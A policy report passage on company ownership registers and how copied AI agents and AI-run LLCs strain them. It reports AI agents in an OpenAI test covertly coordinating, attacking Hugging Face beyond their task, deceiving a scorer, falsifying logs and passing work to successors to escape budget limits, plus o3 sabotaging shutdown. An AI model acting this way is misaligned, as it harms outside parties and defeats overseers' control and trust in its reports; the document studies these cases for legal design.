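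Purchases by companies from havens did fall further, with the chance that companies from a particular haven bought any property in a given month dropping by 5.7 percentage points relative to the other countries. They bought about 3.6 fewer properties a month per haven, together worth £4.8 million. Across all 53 havens this comes to £255 million a month, or around £5.6 billion by the end of 2023. Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands account for most of the money. Without these five, the estimate shrinks to £25 million a month, or £550 million in total.

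Most existing owners stayed. The number of properties held through havens fell by about 5 percent relative to the comparison group, and the statistical evidence for even that is weak. Selling would not have kept an owner anonymous, because the law required a company to register before it could sell. The researchers found no effect on house prices.

Sanctions could also explain the fall in purchases, because they began at the same time. To test this, the researchers removed the havens most popular with Russians one at a time. For most measures, they could remove between ten and thirteen before the fall stopped being statistically significant, and the estimates stayed roughly the same size after that. Purchases also kept falling after August 2022, when the register opened. Disclosure therefore probably deterred some non-Russian buyers, although the invasion makes it hard to say how many.

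An earlier study by the same three researchers found no evidence that the confidential American scheme, which began in Manhattan and Miami and grew to cover 21 counties, reduced investment in expensive housing. They think public access explains why the British law had more effect, but they could not test this. The British law also enforced compliance more strongly, since a company that did not register could not get title to property it had bought. That may have mattered as much as buyers' fear of journalists.

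### Where the money may have gone

A buyer who wants to avoid the overseas register could set up a British company instead. Collin and colleagues tested for this by flagging British companies with warning signs, such as owners in tax havens or an address shared with a great many other companies, and checking whether their purchases rose in the areas that offshore buyers had favoured. They found no consistent rise, but one measure showed about 1.4 extra suspicious transactions a month in each of those areas, so some buyers may have switched.

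There is more evidence that owners kept their property and hid behind trusts and nominees. Property holdings tended to fall least for the havens whose companies most often concealed their real owners. The original law did not require the people who set up or benefited from a trust to appear on the public register, although the tax authority received their details. Owners who already had a trust therefore had little reason to sell.

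The study covers only England and Wales, so it cannot show whether buyers moved their money to another country. Buyers who switched from a haven company to one in the comparison group would also inflate the estimated effect. Investors have moved money to avoid disclosure before. Bomare and Le Guern Herry, whom Collin and colleagues cite, estimate that when governments began to exchange information about foreign bank accounts, investors seeking to avoid it put up to $45 billion into British property through offshore companies between 2013 and 2016.

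Some owners appear to have closed their Luxembourg companies after the country opened its public register in 2019. In 2020, Luxembourg removed more companies from its books than it added, for the first time in its history. Transparency International EU treats this as a sign of how much secrecy the country had offered. But 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and some of the companies may have been dormant and no longer worth the paperwork.

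None of this research measures crime. Collin and colleagues use purchases from tax havens as a stand-in for money whose owners want secrecy, and some of the £5.6 billion must have belonged to honest people who value their privacy. Fewer purchases also don't show that there was less corruption, because an official who decides against buying a flat in London still has the bribe.

### FATF's effectiveness ratings

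FATF's peer reviews rate a country's effectiveness at preventing the misuse of companies and trusts as high, substantial, moderate or low. In its 2022 report on compliance worldwide, FATF found that 52 percent of countries had adequate laws on ownership transparency. Fewer than one in ten were substantially effective in practice, as FST Media reported. Those figures predate most of the reforms that followed FATF's stricter standard.

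More recent reviews suggest that beneficial ownership remains a weak point. FATF rated Italy "substantial" in eight of the eleven areas it assesses, but only "moderate" for corporate transparency, according to ACAMS's *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard*.

FATF (2026) has published its evaluation of the United States, based on a visit in March 2026, a year after the Treasury stopped requiring domestic companies to report their owners. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), the country received the lowest rating, "low", for ownership transparency and went into enhanced follow-up, which involves closer monitoring. The Isle of Man GSC's guide to the ratings defines "low" as achieving the goal to a negligible extent or not at all. The "largely compliant" grade that the United States received in 2024 covered only its laws.

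These ratings are expert judgements about a whole system, including police powers and banks' checks as well as any register. A country with an excellent register could still score badly because nobody prosecutes nominees.

### The case against registers

Critics of registers point first to the cost of compliance. In a Companies House survey, 86 percent of customers found verification straightforward, which suggests that it can be fairly easy to comply. Companies House also cites an estimate that verifying everyone on the register is worth between £210 million and £400 million a year in greater transparency. This benefit goes largely to honest businesses that want to know whom they are dealing with, so it doesn't depend on catching criminals. However, the entries must be true, and a register full of nominees would be worth little.

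Privacy is a more difficult objection, because the people most exposed may have done nothing wrong. If Collin and colleagues are right that public scrutiny deterred buyers in Britain, the EU weakens deterrence by limiting access to people with a legitimate interest. But their evidence for this comes from comparing two schemes that also differed in several other ways, and it would be rash to publish millions of people's details on that basis.

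The critics also say that honest owners will file and criminals will lie. The audits largely support this, at least for offshore companies. Defenders can reply that lying is difficult and risky. The owner must find a nominee he trusts with his property, both risk prosecution, and the false entry is evidence against them if anyone discovers the truth. Purchases fell even though the register was easy to cheat, which suggests that some buyers did not want to take that risk. How long the fall lasts will depend on enforcement, and the rising share of companies that claim to have no owner is a bad sign. Collin and colleagues recommend that Britain bring trusts into the public register and use Companies House's new powers to challenge suspected nominees.

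## How far is copying an AI agent like forming a company?

The British register of companies lists every British company, though it may name the wrong owner, because a company does not exist until the registrar enters it. Nobody has such a list of AI agents. Arbel and colleagues compare people who hide behind a crowd of agents with people who set up subsidiaries of subsidiaries, and add that starting another instance is "millions of times easier" than creating a company. They don't explain the figure, but copying is clearly easier. Copies also differ from companies in more than speed and price. Some of the ownership rules depend on facts about companies that are not true of copies, so stricter versions of those rules might not be enough for agents.

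### Companies formed and agents started

People formed 334,461 corporations, LLCs, partnerships and trusts in Delaware in 2025, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*. Quarterly figures from Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK July to September 2025* and *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* add up to about 815,000 new companies and about 787,000 dissolutions in the UK in the year to March 2026.

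Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and had 1.5 million registered agents within days. The security firm Wiz got into its database and found only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site put no limit on registrations. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. Britain registers fewer companies than that in a year.

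The number of Moltbook accounts is a poor measure of how many agents were at work. Moltbook could not distinguish an agent from a human with a script, and many accounts, like shelf companies, may never have been used. The average per person is also misleading, because if Nagli's million accounts are among the 1.5 million, everyone else averaged about 30.

An OpenAI experiment gives a better idea of how many agents one operator can run. In July 2026 the company started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Delaware, which forms about 900 entities a day, would need three weeks to form even 20,000. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The figures for the experiment come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,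 reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out with the safety group Redwood Research.

### What the two have in common

A person who controls fifty LLCs looks like fifty customers to a bank that doesn't ask who owns them, just as someone with fifty agents can look like fifty users to a website. Either person can then exceed a limit that applies to each company or account separately. For example, if a ticket seller allows four tickets per account, a tout whose agents open 250 accounts can buy 1,000 tickets. As with the owner who splits a stake among relatives, the remedy is to add the amounts together, which again requires knowing who controls each company or account.

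Companies and copies of an agent are both cheap, but agents are much cheaper to keep in reserve. Delaware taxes an LLC even when it is idle, whereas an agent costs nothing until somebody starts it. The cost of running a swarm of agents grows with the amount of work it does.

A company or an agent can also disappear after causing harm. A dissolved British company leaves behind its filings and the names of its directors, and its creditors can apply to have it restored to the register. When an instance of an agent stops, the records that remain depend on whoever ran it. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped at about the same time, early on 12 July, including every main coordinator that METR had identified. METR does not know why, but it could still study them because OpenAI had kept transcripts of their work. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer may keep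 no transcripts.

### A copy needs no registration

Registration gives the state a chance to set conditions. Companies House can demand proof of identity before it accepts a new director, and it can start to remove a company from the register if it has no directors or fails to file its accounts. No official has a similar chance when an agent starts a copy of itself.

Software can supply part of the missing record. Companies already use technical protocols that let one agent identify itself to another. But according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), these protocols show only that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, not who is legally responsible for it. The paper also counts a copy that an agent makes of itself as a separate agent. A law that used this definition would have to deal with all seventeen copies in the story of the slow internet connection,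 some of which might exist for only a few minutes. The paper cites Anthropic research from October 2026 which suggests that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. In that case, even a commercial computing provider would have no record of the new copy.

### Copying does not divide anyone's assets

Dividing a business among companies puts assets out of a victim's reach, but copying an agent does not, because an agent cannot legally own anything. If the trucking business in the earlier example stays in one company and uses ten agents to dispatch its trucks, a victim can still claim the whole fleet.

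The person or business behind an agent also cannot simply blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But a principal will not necessarily owe damages for everything an agent does. Courts have yet to settle whether a principal who took reasonable care should still pay, and a user may have had no practical way to foresee what the agent would do.

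An owner who wants to protect his assets can place a shell company between himself and the agent. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, points out that a victim might trace the agent to a properly registered company and find nothing to collect. This danger comes from limited liability, and the owner could create it with one agent or with a human driver. Copying alone makes it harder to tell who acted, but it does not reduce what the principal owes.

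### Copies do their own work

A shell company does nothing until somebody acts for it. An owner with fifty shells has to sign the papers himself or pay nominees to do it, and any of them could become a witness. Copies of an AI agent do the work themselves, so one person can run a large operation with few or no human accomplices.

AI agents also work faster than officials do. In the OpenAI experiment, more than fifty agents joined the main message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one. Early on 11 July, one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face, and by the afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. Hugging Face had cut off their access by 13 July. By contrast, an EU registrar has 12 working days to decide whether a journalist may see who owns a company.

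A shell company also has no aims apart from those of the people who control it, but an AI agent may. OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task. Finding a shell's controller usually identifies the person who wanted the transaction, but an agent's principal may have wanted something else.

### Many copies can fail at once

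Copies of one model share its flaws, so a situation that misleads one may mislead them all. Suppose a business runs 100 agents. Each has a 1 percent chance per year of making a mistake that costs somebody $10,000. The business has $50,000 and is liable for every mistake. (All these figures are invented.)

The expected harm is $10,000 a year, whether or not the mistakes happen together. If the agents fail independently, there will usually be no more than two mistakes in a year. The business can almost always pay for them, so its expected payment is close to $10,000. If the agents instead share a flaw that has a 1 percent chance of making all 100 fail together, the harm when they fail would be $1 million, of which the business could pay only $50,000. Its expected payment falls to 1 percent of $50,000, or $500, which makes the business nearly judgment-proof even though it has formed no extra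 companies.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because they have different tasks and instructions. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95 percent of the agents were instances of one internal OpenAI model. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. A shared flaw could explain this, but the agents were also persuading each other, and many had the same reason to cheat, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

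### Thin identity, thick identity and the twins

Thin identity is the link between an AI's action and a human or organisation. Arbel and colleagues expect people to resist it even when they have nothing criminal to hide. Anyone who fears a lawsuit would prefer that nobody could trace an agent to them.

They also argue that thin identity is not enough. Suppose an employee of a supermarket chain commits a murder. A law that could punish only the chain would deter such crimes poorly, because managers cannot constantly watch everyone, while the employee can prevent the murder by not committing it. They see an AI agent as similar to the employee, since its goals come from a mixture of training, instructions and circumstances, and no human reviews each of its decisions. They therefore want the law to be able to penalise the agent directly, for example by taking money it needs for its goals. The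 agent need not be conscious for this to work, as long as it avoids actions that would set its goals back.

Shruti Rajagopalan, a George Mason University researcher whom Pearson quotes, disagrees. She holds that AI can act intelligently but only humans respond to the incentives law creates. The behaviour of the Hugging Face agents gives some support to both sides. They believed an automated scorer would fail them if it caught them cheating, so they changed what they did. But much of what they did was try to deceive the scorer, which is not the response a legislature would want.

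If penalties can deter agents at all, they have to fall on the right ones. That requires thick identity, which means knowing which instances act as one. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law needs to tell the twins apart and punish the one who did it.

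Suppose each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Then punishing one achieves nothing while the other succeeds. Anna may confess to everything Betty does, or give Betty all her property so that victims cannot take it. The law then has to treat the twins as one actor and punish both. A Brazilian court dealt with a milder version of the problem when a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was a child's father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

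Someone who owns ten taxi companies doesn't mind which one loses a lawsuit if the money is safe in the other nine. A court that wants to treat the companies as one business can look at their share records and accounts, but no comparable record shows whether two AI agents share a goal. Having the same model doesn't show that they do, since two copies may work for rival firms, and agents built on different models can work together.

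There is a little evidence on whether models act in the interest of their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that some models extend their self-interest to copies of themselves. But a reaction to one added sentence is weak evidence of a lasting goal, and basing a system of penalties on it would be unwise.

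### Why agents are hard to count

Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why it is hard to say where one agent ends and another begins:

- **Swarms.** An agent and the copies it starts may be one actor or many.
- **Mixed models.** Agents from several developers can work on one task, so counting by model may split up a single actor.
- **Gradual replacement.** A developer can update an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left.
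- **Short lives.** Some instances last for minutes and others for years, and a rule that suits one kind may not suit the other.
- **Copying.** A copy may receive only the model, or also the original's instructions and memory. If two copies each inherit different parts, it is unclear which of them continues the original.
- **Hidden goals.** Researchers cannot reliably read a model's goals from its numbers, and two instances that behave alike may want different things.

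Company law avoids the problem of gradual replacement by treating a corporation with new shareholders, directors and staff as the same corporation if it is registered as the same one. This rule provides certainty, but the register counts legal persons rather than businesses, so it would list William Carlton's taxi fleet as ten companies. Legislators could adopt an equally arbitrary unit for agents, and some proposals would do so by giving agents identifiers or a special kind of company. That would make agents countable, but it would not show which of them were working together.

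### Who did what in the Hugging Face attack

The attack was an easy case for thin identity because OpenAI had developed the models and was running the agents. Pearson notes that Hugging Face would have an obvious defendant if it wanted to sue. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

Working out what each agent had done was much harder. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. Because most transcripts were far too long to read, the investigators gave much of the work to other AI agents, which made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that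 they had misled it.

The records were also imperfect. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 7 percent of transcripts, apparently as small tests. METR first thought that the name "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent.

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), that agent had taken over from another with a similar name, which was running out of its computing budget and handed its work to a successor that had more. A limit on each agent's budget therefore did not stop the project. The successor gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from this coordinator.

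The agents' motive was not obvious either. Pearson describes them as stealing the answers to the test, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

It is still hard to say whether the 1,200 agents were one actor or many. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, as the devoted twins might. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose, much as a company with few assets has less to lose from a lawsuit. Ending one such agent's run would hardly have deterred the rest. But the agents also quarrelled and got in each other's way, so the group did not always behave like a single actor.

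METR had the operator's cooperation and a nearly complete set of records. An investigator who finds a few traces of a swarm on rented computers would have neither, and would also have to find the operator.

### Which parts of the comparison bear weight

The comparison is useful for company rules that focus on the person who controls the separate companies, but much less useful for rules that depend on what a company is.

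| What company rules rely on | Is it also true of copied agents? |
|---|---|
| One person may control many units, so the law adds them together | Yes |
| The state can ask questions before a unit exists | No, because nobody has to register a copy |
| Each unit has its own assets, which a victim can claim | No, unless the owner also forms a company |
| A unit acts only through people, whom investigators can question | Often not |
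| Officials can identify one unit and follow it over time | Only if the operator keeps good records |

For many purposes, the law may not need to count agents. If Ruth Kessler's agents cheat a supplier and the law holds her responsible, she owes the same amount whether she used five agents or five hundred. The number matters when a licence, a spending limit or a penalty applies to each agent separately. Thick identity matters most when nobody can find a principal who can pay, or when the principal could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

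## Who is the beneficial owner of a company run by an AI?

Beneficial ownership rules assume that every chain of companies ends at a human, even if nobody can find out who it is. That assumption may not hold when an AI makes all of a company's decisions. The person who owns the company may not control it, and a founder who walks away may leave behind a company that no human owns or controls. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows such a company.

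### How an LLC could lose its last member

Bayern's method relies on the operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC. Such a contract can bind people even if no human knows what it requires on a given day. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he mentions a colleague whose pay rise came from a bulk computer process. The rise was binding, though perhaps no human knew the figure. An operating agreement can likewise commit an LLC to do whatever a particular program decides.

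Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps. Suppose Ruth Kessler wants software to run an online storage business:

1. Ruth forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the software decides.
3. She transfers the software and its computers to the LLC.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

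The software can then use all the LLC's legal powers. Regulators and creditors can still pursue the company, but the agreement gives no human the right to overrule the software.

*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) begins with an ordinary family company whose agreement gives the children thirty days after the second parent's death to become members. The company could have no members during those thirty days. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the model for statutes in more than twenty states, allows for such gaps by dissolving an LLC only after 90 consecutive days without members.

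The 90-day limit is a default rule, which applies unless the operating agreement replaces it. It is not on the model law's list of rules that an agreement cannot change, so an agreement could allow 90 years instead. New York's statute is more explicit, allowing 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides (quoted in Bayern, 2019, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*). Only one state needs to allow this, because courts elsewhere generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal governance.

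### Would a court allow it?

Scherer (2018) is the main critic of this reading. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, he argues that a company with no members stops being an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute provides for periods without members. Virginia even allows an LLC to be formed without members.

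Scherer also argued that an operating agreement cannot decide when an LLC must dissolve. Bayern disagrees, citing the official comment to the 2013 version of the model law. The comment treats all the law's grounds for dissolution as defaults that an operating agreement can change, except dissolution by a court or a state agency. A dissolved company also continues to exist while it winds up, which can take years, and software could run it during that period too.

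Scherer objects more broadly that judges would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it. Bayern asks what they would do instead. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover the arrangement eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. The seller has no obvious right to take the house back and keep the money, and the neighbours have suffered no legal wrong. Several states have also changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code, according to Reyes (2021) in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*.

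Bayern makes the stronger argument about the statutory text, but he cites no decision upholding a permanent memberless LLC run by software. His house example is also sympathetic. If the LLC had defrauded a thousand customers, a judge would have a practical reason to look for a way to dissolve it, and Bayern accepts that the state could ask for dissolution.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines the laws Idaho and Utah have passed against AI personhood. A law that only denies personhood to AI might not stop Bayern's method, because the LLC is already a legal person and the software doesn't need to become one.

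### Companies that own each other, and members with no power

Founders could get much the same result without a memberless company. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016, first published in 2015), Bayern describes how to do this with two LLCs. A founder forms companies A and B, gives both an operating agreement that defers to the software, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, so a rule against memberless LLCs doesn't apply. Tracing A's ownership leads to B and then back to A.

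The founder can also keep human members but make them powerless. In Bayern's example, an LLC pays 1,000 strangers a token sum to join, and its agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty promise in advance to vote no, so at most 980 can vote yes and the software stays in charge. If the members held equal stakes, each would own 0.1 percent, far below any reporting threshold.

These structures are harder to challenge than the memberless LLC. Bayern quotes Scherer himself as seeing no provision that would obviously prevent such a setup.

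### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki accepted that the paired companies would work, but questioned Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless LLCs. He then extended the idea to corporations. Although *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes the view that corporate managers must be human, Delaware lets a corporation's founding certificate change the role of the board. LoPucki therefore formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that gave it no board and made an LLC its manager. Delaware accepted the certificate, and later an annual report that named no director.

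LoPucki feared that companies controlled solely by software would do best in crime. Software on its own can encrypt files and collect a ransom in bitcoin, but without an identity it cannot easily use the proceeds to rent an office or open a bank account. A company gives it a lawful identity that businesses are used to dealing with, whereas a fake human identity is a fraud that somebody may expose. The company can also hire people for work that requires a human body.

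He gave three reasons why such a company would be more dangerous than one run by a human. It may lack the scruples that would stop even a fairly unscrupulous person. Nobody can threaten its controller with prison. And it can multiply by forming another company and copying the software. If a company had a copy in each of ten jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction had a 90 percent chance of banning such companies, on average one copy would survive. Assuming the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

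How ruthless the software is depends on how its developer trained it. It could be deterred if, as Arbel and colleagues argue, an AI needs money for its goals and a court can take that money away. Copying the AI makes seizing the money harder, because each company has its own assets.

Founders could also avoid a ban by forming the company in a jurisdiction without one. They could still do business elsewhere, and the law of the place of formation would continue to govern the company's internal affairs. Existing companies can often move too. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six offered companies at least one way to move both in and out. Some governments also have money at stake because they sell incorporations, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. LoPucki concluded that a ban would achieve little until nearly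 every jurisdiction adopted it.

The history of ownership rules only partly supports LoPucki. Competition for incorporations did not stop tax havens from tightening their checks on customers. He also thought American ownership disclosure was unlikely to become law, and cited a forecast that an earlier bill had a 1 percent chance. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act less than three years after his article, although the Treasury has since undone most of it with an exemption.

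### What Bayern and LoPucki disagree about

Before LoPucki's article, Bayern had argued that memberless companies add little danger because software can already do the same things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki answered that police can arrest that person. Bayern's 2019 essay defers the question of overall danger but argues that the law should deal with harmful conduct directly. He notes that people already use ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive property, and that nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd for that reason.

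Much depends on whether the founder remains legally responsible after leaving. Bayern thinks a designer who releases an unreasonably dangerous system could be liable for negligence even after setting up an LLC. LoPucki argues that under criminal law, a founder who told the software only to maximise profit may not have intended any particular crime, so prosecutors might be able to prove recklessness at most. Both may be right, but a victim or prosecutor must first find the founder.

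### Whom the ownership and control tests would name

Andres Knobel, who leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, applied the international definition to AI-run companies in May 2025. He regards some uses of AI as old problems in a new form. A person may use AI to invent a false owner, which resembles hiring a nominee, or to form companies in bulk, which resembles selling shelf companies. In both cases a human still controls the company, so that human is the beneficial owner under the rules, though somebody still has to find them.

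The outcome is less clear when the AI makes the decisions. The table applies a 25 percent ownership threshold and the control test to Ruth's storage company. The row on developers extends Knobel's cases, since he does not treat developers separately.

| Arrangement | Whom the tests name | What an honest filing would give an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth owns the LLC and can change its agreement | Ruth, by ownership and control | Someone who can explain the company and stop it |
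| Ruth owns the LLC but has given up the power to change its agreement | Ruth, by ownership | Someone with a claim to the profits, who may know little about the decisions |
| Ruth has withdrawn | Nobody | No owner, and perhaps the name of a manager |
| A developer made the AI but has no stake in the LLC | Not the developer, unless it can direct the LLC's decisions | Usually nothing about the developer |
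| Ruth asked an AI to make money, and the AI formed the LLC | Not Ruth, unless she has a stake or gives it orders | Possibly no sign of Ruth |

Knobel describes a founder who has no technical background, pays for an AI service and has no influence over what it does. He suggests that the law might still register this founder because of the ownership stake. But a founder who stays on as sole member of an American LLC usually has more control than Knobel assumes because, as Bayern notes, a sole member can by default rewrite the operating agreement at any time. Even if Ruth never interferes, she can replace the software unless the agreement takes away that power, for instance by requiring an outsider's approval for any amendment.

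LoPucki does not count an algorithm's creator as a person in control once the creator can no longer modify it. A developer that has published its model cannot alter the copies other people run, so it would be hard to say it controls their companies. A developer that runs the model on its own computers could alter it or switch it off, but an electricity supplier can also cut off a factory without being regarded as its beneficial owner. The answer would change if the developer could tell the AI where to send this LLC's money. Even then, if the developer is a company, the investigator would have to find the human who controls it.

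The beneficial owner is hardest to identify when the request to the AI is vague. Knobel imagines someone who asks an open-source AI to make money, after which the AI decides to set up companies and run them. He contrasts this with a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another. The person who chose the prices still controls the company, much as a settlor's instructions govern a trust. A request to "make money" leaves almost every decision to the AI, so it is weak evidence of control. But requests vary in detail, and the definition sets no point at which an instruction becomes too vague to count as control.

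The AI would also have to put somebody's name on the form. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), also by Knobel, points out that Britain's incorporation form asks for the name and address of every initial shareholder. An AI agent has no official name or address, so it could invent a person, impersonate a real one, hire a nominee or buy a shelf company. An investigator would then start from a false name or from someone who had never met the person who made the request.

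### Does naming a senior manager help?

When nobody meets either test, FATF's fallback is to name a senior manager. This helps if Ruth has withdrawn but the LLC employs a human manager, because the investigator can question that person about the company's customers and bank accounts. The manager might also have the passwords.

The fallback is much less useful if the manager is there only to be named on the form. LoPucki describes a market in nominee directors who follow instructions from whoever hired them, and cites two people who were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. Bayern suggests that a software-run LLC could keep a lawyer on retainer whose only power is to respond to lawsuits. A nominee director or a lawyer of this kind could accept legal papers, but might know nothing about why the company acted as it did.

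If no human manages the company, the fallback produces no name. LoPucki argued that a duty to disclose owners would force such a company either to admit that software controls it or to lie, and that investigators could test the lie by questioning the person it named. Informal front men usually confess when police confront them, according to the World Bank and UN study of corruption cases. But while a front man for a human boss can often identify the boss, someone an AI hired by email may sincerely believe that he works for a person.

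If a company run by an AI truthfully stated that it had no beneficial owner, it might attract little attention, because many foreign companies that own British land already state the same, some of them probably falsely.

The original American rule would have kept Ruth's name on record as the company applicant after she withdrew, but her LLC is now exempt. A bank would still ask who runs the business. A company that cannot honestly name anyone would have to lie, hire somebody or do without a bank account.

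### Looking for whoever benefits

Knobel proposes that the definition of a beneficial owner should also cover any human who benefits from an AI-run company, especially financially. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to dividends. Under this test, Ruth would be a beneficial owner if the AI sent her the profits, even if she had no stake and gave no further orders. Registers would need to collect bank account and payment information, because a passport doesn't show who receives the money. Knobel also hopes the test could help make at least one person liable for the harm such a company causes.

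The test works best when somebody wants the money. LoPucki lists other reasons for launching a company and giving up control, including terrorism, philanthropy and curiosity. The storage business might also charge only enough to cover its costs, in which case its main beneficiaries would be customers who pay slightly less. A definition broad enough to include them would fill the register with people who know nothing about the company.

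In the ACAMS Today article, Knobel suggests a simpler rule, that every company must have at least one human liable for it. An official or licensed professional would confirm that this person exists when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. Countries could require the person to be a resident, and would suspend remote company formation until they could reliably detect AI-generated video. The rule would also deal with two companies that own each other. It would slow company formation for honest founders, and some of the humans would be nominees, though a nominee who faced real liability would probably charge more and ask more questions.

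### Has an AI already formed or run a company?

Knobel wrote in August 2025 that companies without humans "may already exist", but he gave no example. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a legal clinic that explored whether an AI could act as the managing member of a Wyoming company, but it does not establish that an AI took charge of a real business. LoPucki, a law professor, formed a real company, BA 230 Corporation, to test Delaware's rules on boards. It shows what the state would accept on paper, but it does not show that software could run a company without him.

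A business that advertises an AI as its chief executive may have a human owner who can dismiss the AI at any time. To verify a claim that the AI controls the company, an investigator would need the operating agreement, to see who can change it, and the bank's records, to see who can move the money. The investigator would also need to know who pays for the computers and who can switch them off. The Delaware and Wyoming formation papers contain none of this information.

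## What would a register of AI agents record?

The papers filed to form an American company leave out a great deal, but they give an address where a creditor can serve a lawsuit. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that AI agents trading in markets need at least this. If an agent orders flour from a mill and never pays, the mill may have no reliable way to find out whose agent it was, and so whom to sue.

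Hadfield traces registration back to early states, which needed to know whom to tax. The Qin dynasty began to impose surnames on China's population in the fourth century BC. Modern registers of doctors, lawyers and stockbrokers also give governments a way to penalise people, because someone who loses registration loses the right to practise. Governments register cars, pesticides and medical devices too. China has registers for algorithms and chatbots, but the United States has none specifically for AI.

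Anyone designing a register of AI agents has to decide what gets a number, because an agent, unlike a car that keeps one number plate for as long as it is on the road, can start many copies of itself and stop them all the same day.

### What each proposal would put on record

Much of the discussion starts from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes giving every instance an identifier. The paper treats an instance as roughly one user's conversation with an AI system. The identifier would lead to information about the instance, as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history. The paper suggests starting with documentation of the AI system, a database of incidents involving the system, and the identifiers of any instances that started this instance or were started by it.

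The links between parent and child agents matter most for copies. Suppose a user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies. If the telephone company records each caller's identifier, police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues accept that police might find them anyway by tracing internet addresses, in which case the identifiers would only save time. A user could also break a link by pasting the text of one conversation into a new one.

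Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August 2026 workshop. A third-party registry would record which person or organisation stands behind an agent and issue the agent a pseudonymous identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier would mean little to a passer-by, but someone the agent harmed could ask the registry to trace it. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the models it uses, the tests those models have been through, the company that provides the agent, its principal, and what it may do and with whose approval. A shop could ignore the registry for a small sale, check only that the identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile.

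*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier adds a defined set of facts about the agent and offers legal protections in return. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available to pay claims, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the information to help insurers price the risks of agents. He also expects legal protections and cheaper insurance to attract registrations without a government mandate.

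Of these designs, only Werbach's full tier requires a financial guarantee for an agent. A bond helps only if it is large enough, and the minimum insurance on William Carlton's taxis was too small. Werbach also uses limited liability as an incentive, which is risky if owners can get it at the standard tier, where they don't have to guarantee any money.

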